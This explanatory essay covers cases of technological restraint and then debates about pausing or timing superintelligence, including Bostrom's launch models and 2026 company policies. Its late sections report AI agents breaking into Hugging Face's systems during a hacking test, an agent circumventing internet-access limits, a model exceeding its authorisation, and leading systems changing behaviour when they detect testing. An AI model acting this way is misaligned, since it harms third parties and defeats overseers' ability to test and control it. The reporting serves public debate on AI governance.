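The first is by Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) is his summary of a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In later comments on the project, Maas put the list at about 160 candidate cases, said that many needed much more analysis, and described his ratings of how strong the restraint was as subjective. The cases have very different causes:

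- The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.
- Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.
- English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

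Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests. He suspects his list is too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records, while new weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a similar argument a few months later in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She listed technologies, including nuclear energy, gene drives and human cloning, that she guessed were valuable but had developed much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators, she writes, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria,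 but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The group then began to collect cases more strictly. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its researchers search for possible cases, choose promising ones and answer a fixed set of questions about each. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

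| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

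These estimates are very uncertain. In its summary of the same studies, the group says only that faster vaccine trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives. It also explains that cautious regulators can resist such large gains because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for failing to approve something good.

Critics object that many of the technologies in these collections may have failed for ordinary commercial or technical reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel finds this very implausible and points to batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. It's also hard to see what use any government would have had for a 10-gigaton bomb. Maas accepts that some developers gave up because they thought a technology would be too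 expensive or would not work, and Grace acknowledges that some weapons on her list may not be useful.

The stricter definition used by AI Impacts is meant to exclude such cases, but it doesn't fully succeed. The group is most unsure about who would have received the gains. Nuclear power would improve public health, for instance, but no power company can charge for cleaner air, so a company that gives up this benefit isn't resisting much temptation.

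Some restraint was also incomplete. According to Maastricht University (2019), the American government stopped funding cloud seeding on a large scale after the public learned that the military had used it in the Vietnam War. Preliminary research by Zahar Koretsky found that the loss of funding had little effect on small drought-prevention projects, which continued.

The collections can't show how often restraint works, because the people who compiled them looked for successes and have checked only a few. They do refute the claim that people build everything that would be profitable or powerful. How reassuring this is depends on the technology. AI Impacts notes that most past risks grew with the amount that people built, so a country that built half as many reactors had roughly half the risk. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nine developers out of ten may not be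 enough. Human gene editing is a small-scale example of this problem. Almost every country refrained, but one scientist in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

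In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Compliance was voluntary, but the letter was influential because the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique for joining DNA and had the most to gain from using it.

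The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as the feared harms did not appear. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

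Bostrom and colleagues treat the moratorium as a successful answer to the curse, because it replaced many separate judgments with a joint one. The pause also did little harm. It lasted seven months, and people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. At most, it delayed later benefits by seven months without preventing any of them.

The harm condition did not strictly require the pause, since nobody in 1974 could say that the experiments would *likely* make severe harm more probable. The scientists stopped because they did not know whether they would, and they used the time to think about how to find out. The best-known example of restraint in science therefore fits the earlier suggestion that a temporary pause should need less evidence.

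No one knows whether the pause prevented any harm. Later experience suggests that most of the experiments were safe. If so, the main benefits of the pause were the safety rules and the public trust that came with them. Critics have complained that the scientists mostly kept the decision to themselves and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda.

This would be harder to repeat with a technology that many people can already use. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and no large industry depended on the results. Those conditions changed within a few years, when companies such as Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, began to sell products made with the technique.

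### Golden Rice: a disputed loss

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues announced the first version in 2000. The World Health Organization has estimated that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Environmental groups, especially Greenpeace, opposed the rice, and more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter in 2016 asking them to stop.

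The best-known estimate of the harm from delay is by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014), who calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because it had not approved Golden Rice. They reasoned that the government would have approved the rice unless it saw costs of at least $199 million a year in doing so, and they took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

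The calculation assumes that farmers could have grown effective Golden Rice from the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A second version, published in 2005, had up to 23 times as much, but breeders then had to transfer the trait into local varieties without reducing their yield. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that this breeding problem was the main cause of the delay in the Philippines, where the rice yielded less than local varieties in field tests. If caution caused only three of the ten years of delay, and the loss was the same each year, the loss from caution in India would be about 400,000 years of life.

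The rice's benefit is also uncertain. Alexander Stein and colleagues (2006) estimated that it could remove 9% to 59% of the health damage that vitamin A deficiency causes in India, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used it. In the Philippines, the share of young children with the deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while the government was giving out vitamin A capsules. The rice should therefore be compared with existing capsule programs, though capsules miss some children and someone has to keep paying for them.

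These points reduce the estimated loss but don't remove it. Opponents and regulators clearly caused part of the delay. Activists destroyed a test plot in the Philippines in 2013. The country approved the rice for planting in 2021, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, citing the precautionary principle and a lack of scientific certainty that the rice was safe. Bangladesh received an application in 2017 and had not decided several years later.

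This resembles the reverse form of the curse. A developer needs food regulators, environmental regulators and courts in each country to agree, and any one of them can stop the rice there. The asymmetry of blame that AI Impacts describes makes each of them more cautious.

None of the four readings of the principle requires avoiding Golden Rice. Nobody has produced good evidence that it would make severe harm more probable, and it would make a benefit more probable, whether or not that benefit is profound. The case counts against rules that apply to any unproven harm, like the Wingspread statement, but much less against one that applies only when severe harm would likely become more probable.

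### Mirror bacteria: refusing before anyone can build

Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist, would be an artificial organism built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an article in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, asking researchers not to create one.

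In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the paper "Confronting risks of mirror life" against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would not attack it. It might then spread through the environment and fatally infect many species, with no way to recall it. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody make one without compelling new evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to do so. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells themselves but had given up that goal.

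The benefits seem small in comparison. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The scientists wanted that research to continue. A mirror bacterium might make some of the molecules more cheaply, and studying it might answer questions about the origin of life, but it's hard to think of a profound benefit that would depend on the bacterium.

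Under the either-condition, harm-first and weighing readings, people should avoid mirror bacteria if the warning about harm is right. Under the both-conditions reading, they should do so only if the risk of catastrophe also lowers the chance of profound benefit by more than any uses of mirror bacteria would raise it.

Critics have mostly disputed how far the restrictions should reach. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose group makes mirror-image versions of enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were far beyond anyone's abilities, and that fear of them should not stop research on mirror molecules. The disagreement is partly about what would happen without that research. If other advances will make mirror bacteria possible anyway, stopping one line of molecular research only delays them, but if that line would remove the main obstacle, allowing it to continue could bring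 the danger closer even though no single experiment is harmful.

Others question the warning itself, because a mirror bacterium could not digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat and so might grow poorly outside a laboratory. The 2024 report concluded that it could probably find enough, but nobody can test this directly without creating a mirror bacterium. Experiments on isolated mirror molecules can safely reduce some of the uncertainty, for example by showing how immune cells respond to them.

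Refusal has unusually good prospects here. As with recombinant DNA, the people asking for restraint are among those best placed to do the work. They are also asking much earlier, before any laboratory has the ability and before any company relies on the product. Under the unilateralist's curse, this is the best time to agree, because no one can yet go ahead alone and each actor who gains the ability adds to the risk. At this stage, a refusal by one funder or one leading laboratory can also still delay the technology.

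But an agreement among scientists does not bind people who never joined it. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and noted that governments still had not agreed on a plan to deal with it. The pause on recombinant DNA had to last only seven months, whereas a refusal to create mirror bacteria would have to last until someone shows that they are safe, which may never happen, and would have to hold in every country that becomes able to create them.

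## Advanced AI as a test of the principle, 2018 to 2026

Advanced AI is a harder case than mirror bacteria because several companies are already building it and its supporters expect it to cure most diseases. Its critics expect it to raise the risk of human extinction, and many people expect both. It is the leading current example of a technology that might make both severe harm and profound benefit more probable.

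### Google's list

In June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, Google published a set of AI principles. *AI at Google* (2018), by its chief executive Sundar Pichai, listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

- technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
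- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

When a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is close to the weighing reading, because the word "overall" lets benefits offset harms, though "substantially" favours caution. But the list ruled out weapons even if Google thought a particular weapon would do more good than harm, and it had nothing like the benefit condition.

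Google removed the list of outright refusals in February 2025 but kept the weighing test. In its revised principles, Google promises to develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In the announcement, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, described a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. The new rule is harder to enforce, even if Google applies it honestly, because outsiders can usually tell whether a product is a weapon but can't easily check a company's estimate that benefits exceed risks.

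### A prohibition with two conditions

The best-known recent call for refusal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

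The prohibition requires less evidence of danger than the harm condition. If experts were evenly split on whether superintelligence would make a catastrophe more or less probable, the harm condition would not apply, but the prohibition would remain because there would be no consensus on safety.

Requiring public support adds a demand for consent that the principle lacks. The public could then refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it was safe. Knutsson's argument against exposing people to extreme risks without their consent supports such a requirement, although a majority's consent would still leave a minority exposed against its will.

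Neither condition mentions lost benefits. The statement says AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but it distinguishes these tools from superintelligence. If narrower tools can cure most diseases, little is lost by prohibiting superintelligence, but if only superintelligence can do it, the prohibition, which has no end date, makes a profound benefit less probable for as long as it lasts.

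### The case against a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States should avoid racing China to build superintelligence, because it could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the technology. Their position is weaker than a prohibition.

A race could cause a war even if neither country wanted one. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might expect to win a conflict. A country might also attack first if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that such an attack might not happen, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they think leaders might take the risk if they saw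 a rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

Their argument about losing control depends on safe AI taking longer to build than unsafe AI. A race would shorten the time for safety research, draw money and staff away from it, and make the two countries less willing to share results. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The survey shows that the concern is common in the field, but an AI that seeks power might not gain it.

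The main argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires China to tolerate being overtaken and the American government to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They also doubt that China is racing. American companies, which stand to gain from the idea of a race, have done much to spread it, and China might start to race if it came to believe them.

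This is a strong case against racing, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an international ban would last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They prefer joint safety research, with each country sharing what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing reduces the risk of severe harm without giving up the benefit, so the principle's two conditions don't conflict as long as safety research keeps pace with the technology.

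### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Baum and Jones compared dangerous technologies to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says risky surgery is a better comparison, because people who refuse superintelligence will still die, mostly from ageing and disease, which it might be able to cure. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen their lives on average.

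In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when *x* is below about 97%.

More generally, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when *x* is less than 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the cut-off would be 33%, or 67% if it also doubled the quality of life. The 97% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years.

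It also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In later versions of the model, he makes extra years gradually less valuable, using a curvature of 0.26 from research in health economics. Curvature works like γ in Jones's models, but for years of life instead of consumption. For fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the cut-off only to 93%, but a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. The result is therefore much less secure for people who care mainly about living out a normal lifespan.

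An average also doesn't show how years of life are divided among people. Bostrom says the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass the test, because average life expectancy would be 42 years. Most people would find that outcome appalling. A rule for a whole society would need to limit how many people may be sacrificed for the others, and a calculation of life expectancy doesn't supply that limit.

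### How long to wait

Few people have to choose between launching superintelligence today and giving it up forever. In Bostrom's second model, people can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk, but about 2.5% of them die during each year of delay.

If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *s*, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*). After that, another year of research saves fewer expected years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The table gives his formula's results for several cases.

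| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch once the risk is at most | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Wait if the risk starts at 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Wait if the risk starts at 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Wait if the risk starts at 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

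In Bostrom's model, an early launch can be best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because most of the achievable safety comes soon. The best launch date is latest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

Other assumptions change the length of the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% raises the wait from 9.4 years to about 11, because the distant years that superintelligence might add count for less. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. But it never falls below about 3.6 years, however good life becomes, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

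Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system they can study directly. In his more detailed model, progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and then slower. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

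Developers could also use the pause to run tests. In one version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers do best if they launch soon when the system passes repeatedly and wait when it fails. But a system with a 20% risk of killing everyone would pass such a test 80% of the time. Rendall and colleagues add that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which the model does not account for.

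The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off therefore usually favours an earlier date. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would favour a later one. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now.

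### Whose benefit a delay destroys

Someone who dies during a pause never gets the benefit. In the example with a 9.4-year wait, about 21% of the people alive at the start would die before the launch. Someone due to be born a thousand years later would hardly notice the delay, but would never exist if the launch killed everyone.

Suppose the aim in the same kind of model is to make humanity's long-term survival as probable as possible, and that other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. If the risk from superintelligence again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk has fallen below 1%. By then about 61% of the people alive at the start would have died. Two people who agree about every danger could therefore differ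 by almost three decades on when to launch.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already compared the risk of launching AGI with the dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so sharing safety techniques might sometimes encourage them to launch earlier. This complicates Rendall and colleagues' advice to share research, though a technique that removed nearly all the risk would still help everyone.

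McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying advanced AI tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is large compared with all other existential risks, and to increase it when the other risks are larger. Superintelligence might protect people from engineered pathogens or dangerous nanotechnology, so a long delay would leave them exposed. War could make AI itself more dangerous, and so could a "hardware overhang", in which computing power builds up during a pause and progress jumps when the pause ends.

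People who care most about the distant future also have a reason to fear that nobody will ever build advanced AI. Suppose that humanity needs AI to settle other stars, and that without it people live on Earth for another 100,000 years until a natural disaster kills them. If that future has only a billionth of the value humanity could achieve, refusing AI forever is almost as bad as extinction. But this argument depends on a guess that humans could never settle other stars without AI, even in 100,000 years. It also gives no reason to hurry, as Bostrom's own argument in *Astronomical Waste* shows.

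The two arguments for building superintelligence therefore support different policies. Concern for people alive now favours a short pause, even if a substantial risk remains, while concern for the far future favours a pause long enough to make the risk very small, provided the pause eventually ends. Neither argument supports a permanent ban unless death from superintelligence would remain almost certain.

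In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain with anything like current methods, and they want a global ban. They disagree with Bostrom mostly about probability, not values. His simplest model would also reject an immediate launch if the risk were 99%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more generally in *Full Speed Ahead*, where he calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion expected people to cite it for a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, whatever its caveats. Bostrom's caveats are large. In the forum version, he says that he left out the perspective of reducing existential risk and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other important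 factors. His figures therefore help show what people alive now would lose from a delay, but they can't justify a launch date by themselves.

### What the public wants

A decision about superintelligence would affect everyone, and several researchers have asked people outside the industry about AI. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to consider a world without a technology as well as a world with it, which makes their survey unusually relevant to the principle. The 295 participants lived in the United States, and the researchers balanced the sample by age, sex and ethnic group.

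Each participant imagined uses for a system like today's chatbots and for a far more capable one that might exist in five to ten years. They then chose the use they thought AI would change most and rated the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it. Finally, they answered whether developers should build it, and 83% said yes.

The researchers also estimated how strongly each rating predicted this answer. A positive number means that higher ratings went with support for development.

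| Rating | Effect on opinion | Effect on confidence-weighted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of developing | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Harms of developing, from misuse | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Harms of developing, from failures | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Harms of not developing | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Benefits of not developing | −0.20 | −0.23 |

People who thought going without a use of AI would cause serious harm were especially likely to support that use. The effects of expected harm from misuse and failure on people's yes-or-no answers were too small to distinguish from chance. At first sight, this suggests that people care more about what they lose by refusing a technology than about the harm it might do, which would support the benefit condition.

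The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The effects of 0.27 and 0.16 each have a standard error of 0.07, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance, though it is clearer when participants' confidence is taken into account. The ratings may also reflect general attitudes to AI. Over half of the participants who opposed their chosen use also thought that the chatbot-like system should not exist at all, compared with about 14% of the whole sample. The final question, as Mun and colleagues summarise it, also reminded people of the harms of not developing the use but not of the benefits.

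Most importantly, participants judged uses they had thought of themselves, such as planning meals or analysing medical data. Only 5.8% mentioned extinction when they described possible misuse. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept a serious risk of catastrophe for a profound benefit.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults specifically about superhuman AI. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and an option that requires proof of safety is easy to agree with. Still, the results of the two surveys are compatible, because many people may want AI that helps with medicine or household chores but oppose AI that surpasses everyone at everything. The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the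 same distinction.

### What developers did in 2026

AI companies have also made their own rules about when to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

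The old promise resembled the harm-first reading, since it applied regardless of the downsides of pausing. The new policy also depends on what other companies would do. This makes sense if a less careful rival would take the lead during a pause. But if two companies are a month apart and each would pause only with a six-month lead, neither would pause, even if both wanted to. Bostrom thinks any current lead is a few months, so such a condition may rarely be met.

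In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell outsiders what a company is building, but they don't slow the company down. Slowing the whole industry still depended on other companies and governments. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation.

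OpenAI did hold back, but only after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities in July. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. In early September, OpenAI began to release a model called GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its most dangerous hacking abilities.

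Later that month, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

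Shelving a finished model in a close race probably cost OpenAI money, so the decision is good evidence that a company can hold back without a comfortable lead. It is weaker evidence that companies would follow a general principle. OpenAI had just seen its systems misbehave, and it may have feared lawsuits or regulation as much as a catastrophe. It also gave up only one release and still aimed to build superintelligence. Companies that react well to visible failures may still miss a danger that gives no warning.

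### Keeping the option to refuse

People who want to go ahead now might still want the ability to stop later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He imagines an agreement under which governments ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other's compliance.

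Such an agreement is easier to enforce while training needs a lot of hardware. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take ten after about six years at the slower rate, or less than two years at the faster one, and inspectors could not find every group of ten chips.

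Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A government can reconsider its refusal to allow inspections. Tracking chips again after they have spread widely would be difficult, and nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Nor can anyone prove that a dangerous model no longer exists. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. A model that took thousands of chips to train may run on only a few.

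Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence exists and then pausing so that developers can study the actual system, because he expects safety research to go fastest at that point. Barnett instead thinks governments should halt development before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards they might not be able to prevent people from copying and using it. The better policy depends on how much safety researchers can learn from weaker models, and on whether a company can keep a dangerous model secure for months or years. OpenAI's trouble containing its agents in 2026 is a reason to doubt that a company can.

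Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. He wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop reliable ways to monitor how people use chips, require companies to report on their systems' abilities, and start talks between the United States and China. None of this would stop AI development. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits could support these steps as a precaution, because they impose little burden compared with a ban and would be hard to introduce in an emergency.

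Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a pause in AI development could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary pause might become permanent because each new set of leaders finds a reason to wait. He also worries that a badly designed pause would move research to secret military projects or less cooperative countries. Barnett proposes mutual inspection to deal with cheating, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which are much easier to find than copies of a computer program.
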